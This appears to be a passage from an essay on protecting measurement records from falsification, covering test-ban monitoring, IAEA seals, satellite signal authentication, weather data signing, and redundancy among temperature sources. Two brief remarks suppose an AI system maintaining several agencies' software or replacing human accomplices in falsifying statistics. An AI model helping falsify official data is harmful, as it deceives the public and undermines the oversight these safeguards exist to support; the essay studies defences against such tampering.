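| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
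| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles or gases |

Local institutions operate the stations under contract. To prevent these operators from altering data undetected, each station adds a digital signature to its data, and the equipment enclosures have devices that detect tampering. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos advised the network's planners to also authenticate the commands sent to stations, since a forged command could change how a station works. In the system Crawford and Chadwick describe, opening a station adds an alert to its data, and staff check the alert against published maintenance plans.

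The different technologies also back each other up. For example, the network has few underwater microphones in the Arctic and the Mediterranean, but *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains that seismometers on land can detect sound that passes from the sea into the ground. To hide an explosion at sea, a host might therefore have to falsify two kinds of record so that they match.

The Vienna centre sends data on to the treaty's members. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* puts the traffic in both directions at more than 30 gigabytes a day. Members who keep their copies could notice if someone in Vienna later changed the archive.

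The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. This shows that the instruments work, but it is weak evidence of how well the network resists a dishonest host, because North Korea hosts none of the stations and announced the tests itself.

### Russian stations fall silent

A harder case came in August 2019, when an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels, according to RFE/RL. The Fiji Times reported that the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, two days after the explosion. A CTBTO simulation showed the possible radioactive plume reaching Dubna that day and Kirov the next. Two more stations, Zalesovo and Bilibino, stopped on 13 August. The simulated plume reached Zalesovo that day, but Bilibino was outside the area covered by the simulation's map.

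Russian officials told the CTBTO that Dubna and Kirov had communication and network problems, and the Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019). Michael Schöppner, a scientist who worked closely with the CTBTO, was more suspicious. He told the German broadcaster DW that four or five of Russia's seven radionuclide stations had gone offline, and that this could mean someone had deliberately switched off the ones in the path of the air from the explosion. (RFE/RL counts six stations in total.)

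If each of seven stations were down 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least four would be down at once only about 0.02% of the time. But the stations may have shared a communications link, which would make a joint failure much more likely. Bilibino's position also fits a deliberate shutdown less well. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the stations.

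The signatures still prevented anyone without a station's private key from filling the gap with invented clean readings. Crawford and Chadwick note that replaying old readings also fails if the data contain a way to detect it. Cutting the connection was easier than forging readings, but everyone could see that the data had stopped. The head of the CTBTO said publicly that all data were available to member states (The Moscow Times, 2019).

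According to TASS, the stations at Bilibino and Peleduy (the fifth to go silent) were working again by 20 August and sending their missing data. A valid signature on late data shows that the station's key signed them, but not that the equipment was drawing in outside air during the gap, although a tamper alert might raise doubts. Foreign stations were also less help than they would be after an underground test, because in one model the plume stayed almost entirely over Russia.

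### Seals and shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors can measure what is inside a uranium store, but they can't stay there all year, so they may put a seal on the door before they leave.

One kind of IAEA seal uses a cable made of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the rest forms a unique pattern of dots. The inspector photographs the pattern and, on the next visit, checks whether it has changed. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of fibre and record the time whenever someone opens the loop.

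An intact seal saves inspectors from measuring everything again. It is evidence that nobody opened the sealed door, provided nobody could have copied the seal or reopened it without being noticed. It doesn't show that the contents were correct when the inspector closed the door, or that the store has no other exit. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal, including commercial ones, and found that a practised person could defeat most of them quickly with simple tools. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and sends inspectors back to take new measurements.

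The IAEA sometimes shares instruments with a plant's operator or with national or regional inspectors. This saves money and avoids crowding the plant with duplicate equipment, but the agency must still be able to reach its own conclusions. One method is to split the signal close to the sensor and sign the inspectors' copy before it reaches the operator's computers. But the operator still controls the sensor's surroundings and has years to study how the instrument works.

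Arms-control researchers have proposed choosing equipment at random in case the host has rigged it. For example, inspectors might take three of ten supposedly identical instruments back to their own laboratory to dismantle. Like random station audits, this works best against widespread tampering. The chance of picking at least one rigged instrument is 92% if the host rigged five, but 30% if the host rigged only one. The laboratory must also be able to recognise the rigging.

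Hosts also have secrets to protect, which can conflict with checking. From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA worked with the United States and Russia on ways to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing classified details. The instruments were to process the measurements internally and show only whether the container had passed. The two countries needed to be sure that the instruments leaked nothing, and the inspectors needed to be sure that nobody had rigged them. Inspectors who saw only a pass or a fail could not examine residuals or compare measurements.

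Signatures suit such hosts better than encryption, because the host can read each message before it leaves the country but can't change it. But Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, showed in the 1980s that some signatures can carry a few hidden bits of information, so a suspicious host may want to inspect the signing equipment too.

### Signing satellite navigation and weather data

Authentication can also help protect the satellite time signals that many seismometers rely on. The European Union's Galileo satellites authenticate their messages through a free service called OSNMA. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a driving-time recorder that can use it. Some receivers made for precise timing also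 support it.

OSNMA keeps the extra data small by releasing its keys late. A satellite sends a message with a short code made from a secret key and broadcasts that key about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message and checks the code when the key arrives. A forger can't make a valid code before the satellite releases the key, and the receiver rejects codes that arrive afterwards. For this to work, the receiver needs to know the approximate time from another source.

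OSNMA authenticates the data a satellite broadcasts about its position and clock, but not the signals' arrival times, which a receiver also uses to work out its location and the time. If an attacker recorded real signals and rebroadcast them a second late, the messages could still pass the check while a seismometer set its clock wrong by a second. As with the heated thermometer, the attacker would have changed the physical conditions without altering the signed data.

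Another service is meant to authenticate the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Engineers began testing it on some satellites on 3 December 2025 and planned to extend the necessary encryption to the rest during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). OSNMA is also due to start authenticating GPS navigation data. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses receivers around the world to monitor whether each Galileo satellite's messages pass OSNMA's check.

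Weather data have less protection. WMO's *WIS2 Overview* explains that the organisation's new data exchange system, operational since 1 January 2025, uses the public internet instead of private links. When a weather service publishes new data, it sends out a message with a download link. In a draft of the message format, WMO (2024) recommends including a hash so users can tell whether the data were corrupted during the download. The draft lists no field for a signature and states that "no security considerations have been made for this standard".

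An unsigned hash, like the simple codes on a station's data link, can't stop a forger who can recompute it. Comparing copies from the system's shared stores would reveal only changes made after the stores collected the data. The system's manual, WMO (2026), says evaluators should check whether data meet security and authenticity requirements before approving a centre. This check assesses the organisation and doesn't let a user verify a particular reading.

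Developers have known about the gap for some time. In *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?*, an online discussion of the format for aviation weather reports, one participant replied that signatures were not yet in place and that an earlier look at them had raised practical problems. Aviation users have some assurance because they receive the data over a closed network, but people who receive it secondhand may not. WMO's experts met in June 2026 to prepare documents on the new system for a session of its infrastructure commission that November, according to WMO's *Meeting of the Expert Team on WIS2 Implementation and Transition* (2026).

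Signing would be worthwhile because it would let a forecasting centre detect changes made after a national weather service published its data. But if the weather service signed only at its head office, it could still alter the readings before signing them. Signing at the station, as the test-ban network does, would leave far fewer places to alter readings before they are signed.

### Samples, ice and rock

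Physical evidence can sometimes expose a false record years later, even if nobody signed or logged anything at the time. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples and measured their americium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of that isotope has decayed after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, contradicting North Korea's account, but they could not show how much plutonium it had made.

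Other kinds of evidence differ in what they can settle and how soon:

| Evidence | What it can settle | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Whether someone edited the archive, or a brief spike set the day's maximum | At once, for as long as someone keeps them |
| Air filters | Which radioactive particles were in the air | For weeks or decades, depending on the particle |
| Tanks of stored air | Past levels of long-lasting gases | For decades |
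| Ice cores | Average levels of gases such as carbon dioxide | From decades to hundreds of thousands of years later |
| Boreholes | Slow warming or cooling of the ground | From decades to centuries later |

Raw readings take up little storage. If each of the 30 thermometers took a measurement every two seconds, they would produce about 473 million readings a year, which would fit in roughly 2 gigabytes. Keeping copies of the raw readings with a separate organisation would stop a forger from editing both the archive and the evidence. Draelos recommended that test-ban stations store their own data for a short time, which also lets them fill gaps after a connection breaks.

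A stored filter lets a second laboratory repeat a measurement, but some of the radioactive material on it soon decays. Only about 0.1% of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, remains after 80 days, though a laboratory could still find caesium-137 decades later because its half-life is 30 years. Whoever stores the filter must also protect it, since a forger could replace it with a clean one.

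Australian scientists have stored tanks of clean air from Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1978, and researchers have used them to measure gases that nobody was monitoring when the tanks were filled. Ice cores also preserve old air, which is trapped in bubbles as snow buries it. This takes decades at the snowiest sites and thousands of years at the driest. Carbon dioxide rose by about 20 parts per million between 1958 and 1978. If someone had halved that rise in the instrument record, the ice would reveal the change, but it couldn't show that a single month's figure was false, because each layer mixes air from several years.

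Boreholes record temperature because warmth at the surface spreads slowly down into the rock. The effect of a warm day fades within about a metre and that of the yearly cycle within about 20 metres, but a lasting change keeps moving down. Suppose someone had raised the readings of all 30 thermometers by 0.3 °C for the past 50 years. If the ground had really warmed by that much, the rock 50 metres down would now be about 0.11 °C warmer than otherwise. A borehole instrument can measure a difference that small, but tree clearing or groundwater flow can have a larger effect, so researchers would need to compare many boreholes.

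Borehole temperatures can't show which stations' records were falsified or, except very roughly, when the falsification began. Their advantage is that a sceptic can repeat the measurement years later by lowering another thermometer into the same hole.

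## How much redundancy would a society need?

Five sources under five separate controllers would let a country outvote two false versions of its temperature record. Three sources would be enough to detect a problem if two were false. Counting controllers accurately is the hard part, because sources that look separate often answer to the same agency or rely on the same data.

### A count for a national temperature record

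Suppose a country wants to know its average temperature each year, and can draw on the following sources.

| Source | Who should control it | What could tie it to another source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather stations | The national weather service | The service may supply data to the other four |
| Reference network | A separate body, such as a university | The weather service's parent agency may run it |
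| Satellites | A foreign space agency | Analysts may adjust satellite temperatures to match the stations |
| Private and volunteer stations | Many owners | The owners may depend on one manufacturer |
| Reanalysis of past weather | A foreign forecasting centre | It may take in the stations' temperatures or the satellites' data |

If each source has a different controller, a society needs five sources to outvote two false ones (2f + 1, where f is the number of false sources) and three to notice the falsification (f + 1).

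Both rules work best against large falsifications. Suppose the honest errors in each source's yearly average are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If two of the five sources report temperatures that are far too high, the median is the highest of the three honest values, which is about 0.08 °C too high on average. Smaller falsifications take time to notice. An analyst who compares one honest source with one that reads 0.3 °C too high, using a limit of three standard deviations, has a 19% chance of noticing after a year and a 96% chance after five.

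The next table shows what happens when some of the five sources share a controller, assuming that each source has one vote and that a forger has the same independent chance of compromising each controller.

| Arrangement | Controllers | Compromises always outvoted | False majority, at 10% per controller | False majority, at 30% per controller | All five false, at 30% per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
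| All separate | 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 16% | 0.2% |
| One pair shares a controller | 4 | 1 | 2.8% | 22% | 0.8% |
| Two pairs each share one | 3 | 1 | 2.8% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Three sources share one | 3 | 0 | 10% | 30% | 2.7% |

If two of five sources share a controller, a false majority is exactly as likely as it would be with only three separate sources, so the two extra sources do nothing to prevent a false majority. They still help detect falsification, because a forger would have to compromise four controllers to make all the sources agree. If three sources share a controller, compromising that controller is enough to create a false majority. Giving one vote to each controller instead of each source would let the honest controllers outvote the compromised one again.

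The calculation also assumes that one break-in doesn't make the next easier. If all five organisations let the same AI system maintain their software, the count would fall to one.

### Counting the United States

The United States has one of the world's best reference networks, but the network isn't separate from the weather service. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) lists the National Weather Service and NOAA's research office as parts of the same agency, and a laboratory in the research office runs the reference network. That puts the country in the second row of the table at best. It would be in the third row if its two foreign sources were European satellites and a European reanalysis, because largely the same governments pay for both.

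The reference stations also share equipment and people. According to NOAA's *The marathon effort to upgrade ARL's largest meteorological network* (2026), all 139 towers send their data through a NOAA satellite to one NOAA archive. A crew of five replaced the last 94 old transmitters between January 2025 and April 2026. A crew that small is fairly easy for the agency to vet and supervise, but one dishonest member would have had access to much of the network during that time.

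A government can also close a source openly, without falsifying anything, and leave fewer sources to expose a later falsification. The US administration proposed eliminating the research office in its 2026 and 2027 budgets. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration's stated reason was to bring research closer to operations. Senator Cantwell's office (2025) listed the laboratory that runs the reference network among the proposed 2026 cuts. Congress kept the office for 2026, and a House committee's plan for 2027 would keep it with 2% less money.

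The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) is still setting up an international reference network that might eventually help other countries. China's weather service hosts the network's lead centre, which certifies and monitors the stations, according to GCOS's *GSRN Lead Centre*. Thorne, Diamond and colleagues, who had earlier proposed such a network in *Towards a global land surface climate fiducial reference measurements network*, expected each country or region to host and pay for its own stations. A foreign certifier is better than none, but a national service that operates both the reference stations and the country's ordinary network could still alter data from both between inspections.

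Private weather stations can be less independent than their number suggests. In May 2026, about 400,000 home stations stopped working after a commercial dispute between their manufacturer, La Crosse Technology, and the company that broadcast weather information to them (franceinfo, *Un matin, plus rien !*, 2026). The stations relied on a shared signal, and someone who could cut off such a signal might also be able to send false data through it.

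A reanalysis can reconstruct past weather without using land thermometers. *Independent Confirmation of Global Land Warming without the Use of Station Temperatures* (Compo, Sardeshmukh and colleagues, 2013) did this with other observations, including air pressure, and still found the warming that those thermometers had recorded. Falsified thermometer readings therefore could not have produced its result. But several of the team worked at NOAA, so for the United States the reanalysis uses separate data but isn't under separate control. A foreign reanalysis that takes in American station temperatures is run by someone else but would still be exposed to falsified readings.

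The reconstruction reproduced more than 80% of the variation in the thermometer record, according to Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Calculations Provide Independent Confirmation of Global Land Warming Since 1901* (2013). The two records differed in places such as the American Midwest and eastern Brazil, and either could have been wrong. This kind of check is therefore strong evidence about the world's land as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one region. Pielke, a critic quoted in Scientific American, called the approach original but said it had not dealt with differences between daily maximum and minimum temperatures. Falsifying only the daily maximum, the figure that settled the Paris bets, might barely affect a comparison of averages.

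### Who compares the sources?

Five sources can disagree for years without consequence if nobody has the job of comparing them, or if whoever compares them can't publish the result. Someone also has to decide which source is wrong. In practice, the independence of these people matters as much as the independence of the instruments.

Formal protection for the head of a statistical agency can be weak. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a poor jobs report that also sharply cut its estimates for the previous two months. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the figures. He gave no evidence, according to Mutikani's *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026). He fired her even though she was in the middle of a four-year term fixed by law, according to the American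 Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025).

Another safeguard, Senate approval, worked better. The president could remove the commissioner alone, but he needed the Senate's consent for a permanent successor. He withdrew his first choice, a critic of the bureau, after some Republican senators objected. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to approve Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. The bureau had gone a year without a permanent commissioner.

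There is no evidence that anyone falsified the job figures before or after the dismissal. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, said that whistleblowers would expose real meddling, and that lost trust and resources might do more lasting damage. Her confidence in whistleblowers seems reasonable if many employees would have to help falsify the figures, but less so if an AI system could now replace those accomplices, as in the LIGO case.

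An auditor can also provide outside scrutiny. After the Bureau of Labor Statistics released inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024, the Labor Department's inspector general examined it and concluded that it still needed more safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures but watchdog says*). Some American statistical agencies, however, are not allowed to speak directly to the members of Congress who oversee them (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025, *The Nation's Data at Risk*). Such an agency could notice a discrepancy and have to ask its parent department for permission to disclose it.

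A country could settle much of this in advance by giving a separate body the legal right to raw data from all five sources and requiring that body to publish a comparison on a fixed date each month, whatever the result. It could also set in writing how large a gap would start an investigation. If the raw data were also public, a university or a foreign weather service could repeat the comparison and find any gap the body had hidden.

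A panel with one member from each controller could adjudicate disputes. Taking away an accused member's vote would help a forger. If two of five controllers were false and accused an honest one, the remaining four members would split two against two. If the accused member kept its vote, the honest members would win three to two.

### Ten false alarms a day

The body that compares sources will also have to handle many alarms from individual stations. If it checks 10,000 stations every day and each check has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it will get about 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Ten thousand stations is a realistic size for a global system, since about 11,000 report through WMO, according to Thorne and colleagues.

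Checking ten alarms a day on a screen would take 50 minutes, at the five minutes per value that GHCN-Daily's reviewers needed. But if every alarm led to a site visit and each visit took one technician a day, the visits would keep about 17 technicians busy all year. The table shows how much a stricter limit would reduce detection for the running example's noise of 0.5 °C, with each station compared with 29 neighbours.

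| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Chance of catching 2 °C added at one station for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 52% |

A better way to save work is to look for patterns among the alarms. If the body acted only when a station set off alarms on two days in a row, chance would produce about four such cases a year instead of 3,650 single alarms. But the body would then ignore a one-day falsification like the suspected tampering in Paris, so stations whose readings have financial consequences would need a stricter rule.

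Clusters of alarms can also help reveal forgery. If the 10,000 stations were grouped into regions of 30, chance alone would produce three alarms in one region on the same day only about once every two years nationwide. The national total is much less useful because it would normally vary between about 4 and 16 alarms a day, so three or four extra from a forger would be hard to notice. These figures assume that noise at each station is independent. A thunderstorm can set off alarms at several neighbouring stations at once, so clusters without any forgery would be more common than these figures suggest.

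### Turning the checks against honest data

A forger may prefer to cause alarms rather than avoid them. Suppose inspectors can examine 10 alarms a day, and someone causes 90 more at honest stations. If the inspectors choose at random, each alarm has about a 10% chance of being examined, so a real falsification elsewhere will probably be missed. The agency might also loosen its alarm limits in response to the extra alarms, which would help the forger for much longer.

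A forger could also make a good station look bad. If the forger visibly interfered with a reference station, the agency might discard it, and the country would lose its best evidence against the false stations. The agency can protect itself by keeping flagged readings in the archive with a warning, instead of deleting them, and by requiring evidence from a second controller before it excludes a source. However, some false readings will then stay in use while people investigate.

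Accusing the people who produce data is even easier than falsifying the data. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the jobs case, the president's evidence of fraud included the bureau's own corrections of overestimates of about 818,000 jobs in March 2024 and 112,000 later that year. Agencies revise early figures as more data arrive, and an accuser can use the corrections they publish as evidence against them. Climate agencies have the same problem with homogenization. An agency can make such accusations less convincing by publishing its revision rules before anyone knows which way the next revision will go.

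Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the damage by comparing a newspaper-based index of economic uncertainty in the weeks before and after the dismissal. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they estimated that the increase in the index implied about $20 billion in lost output. The bureau's annual budget was $704 million, and they estimated the benefit of preserving trust at about $25 for every dollar of that budget.

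That estimate is very rough. The weak jobs report came out on the same day as the dismissal and could have raised uncertainty by itself. Groshen, one of the team, used to run the bureau, so she has relevant experience but also a stake in its reputation. Even if the true loss was a tenth as large, it would exceed two years of the bureau's budget.

Surveys are less clear about whether the public lost trust. Bowen and colleagues reported that the share of American adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. A later update, the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, puts the June 2025 figure at 55% and the September 2026 figure at 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Much of the public may not have changed its mind, though investors and businesses could still have reacted.

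### A town with one air monitor

Few measurements have as many sources as temperature. A town might learn about its air pollution from one official monitor, a satellite estimate and a few dozen cheap sensors on people's houses. If a different party controls each of these three sources, the town can use the two that agree to overrule one that is false. If two are false, the town can still detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is right.

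In practice, the number of independent controllers is often lower. Sensor companies may adjust their products to agree with official monitors, so a false monitor could make the household sensors false too. That would leave two independent controllers, enough to reveal that one source is false but not which one. The satellite is also imprecise for this purpose, because it measures the whole depth of the atmosphere and people breathe only the air at the bottom. If its estimate for the town could be wrong by 30%, it would not expose an official who lowered every reading by 20%.

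One more independently run instrument would help such a town a great deal, as the US embassy's monitor did in Beijing. The town could also ask another organisation to store the monitor's filters for retesting.

A network with many sampling sites can still have little redundancy if one laboratory analyzes all the samples. NOAA collects air at stations around the world to measure greenhouse gases, but it sends the samples to a single laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. Someone who controlled that laboratory could change the results from every site. A second laboratory that tested duplicate samples would protect against falsification better than another hundred collection sites would. The same article reports that funding problems have already disrupted the network and that the proposed 2027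 budget threatens all of it.

### More stations, or fewer and better protected?

Reference stations cost more than ordinary ones, but less than twice as much in easy locations. Thorne and colleagues estimate that a reference station in such a location costs about $50,000, including installation and the first ten years of operation. One in the Arctic or on a mountain can cost $100,000 or more. The National Park Service's *Appendix G. Descriptions of weather/climate monitoring networks* (2007) gives about $12,000 for a station in an ordinary farming network, plus $2,000 a year for maintenance, or $32,000 over a decade. Inflation has since raised both prices.

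Staff account for much of the cost of a reference network. Thorne and colleagues thought that about 160 well-placed stations could track the yearly temperature of the world's land, with at least ten staff to coordinate them. The stations would cost $8 million to $16 million for the first decade. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, ten staff would add $15 million. This fits the team's estimate of low tens of millions of dollars per decade, considerably less than the cost of a single satellite mission.

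More stations are useful mainly because weather varies over short distances and stations break. About 114 stations are enough to track yearly temperature across the contiguous United States, but they would miss most thunderstorms. After Typhoon Halong damaged many local stations in western Alaska in October 2025, NOAA's reference towers there helped fill the gap. With more stations, a forger who has to heat sensors by hand must also visit more sites, and volunteers who run their own stations may notice when the official readings look odd.

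Extra stations run by the same operator add almost no protection against a forger with access to that operator's computers, and they bring more false alarms and more equipment to protect. Thorne and colleagues recommend against requiring identical instruments throughout a reference network, because one supplier's problems could then disrupt all of it. Using different manufacturers would also limit how much of the network a forger could reach through any one of them.

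The region with 30 thermometers might have $1 million to spend over ten years. If it bought 31 more ordinary stations and gave them to the same operator, that operator could shift 61 readings by the same amount as easily as 30. The region could instead pay a separate body up to $300,000 to run three reference stations. Three random audits a month would cost another $324,000 at $900 each, the cost of an honest pollution audit in Gujarat, though American technicians would charge more. The remaining $376,000 would be enough for a part-time analyst to compare the results and publish them.

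The second plan would be far better at exposing a lasting shift in the regional average. It would do little against someone who uses a hairdryer to heat the thermometer at one airport and win a bet. For that threat, the best purchase is probably a second thermometer at the same airport, run by someone else.
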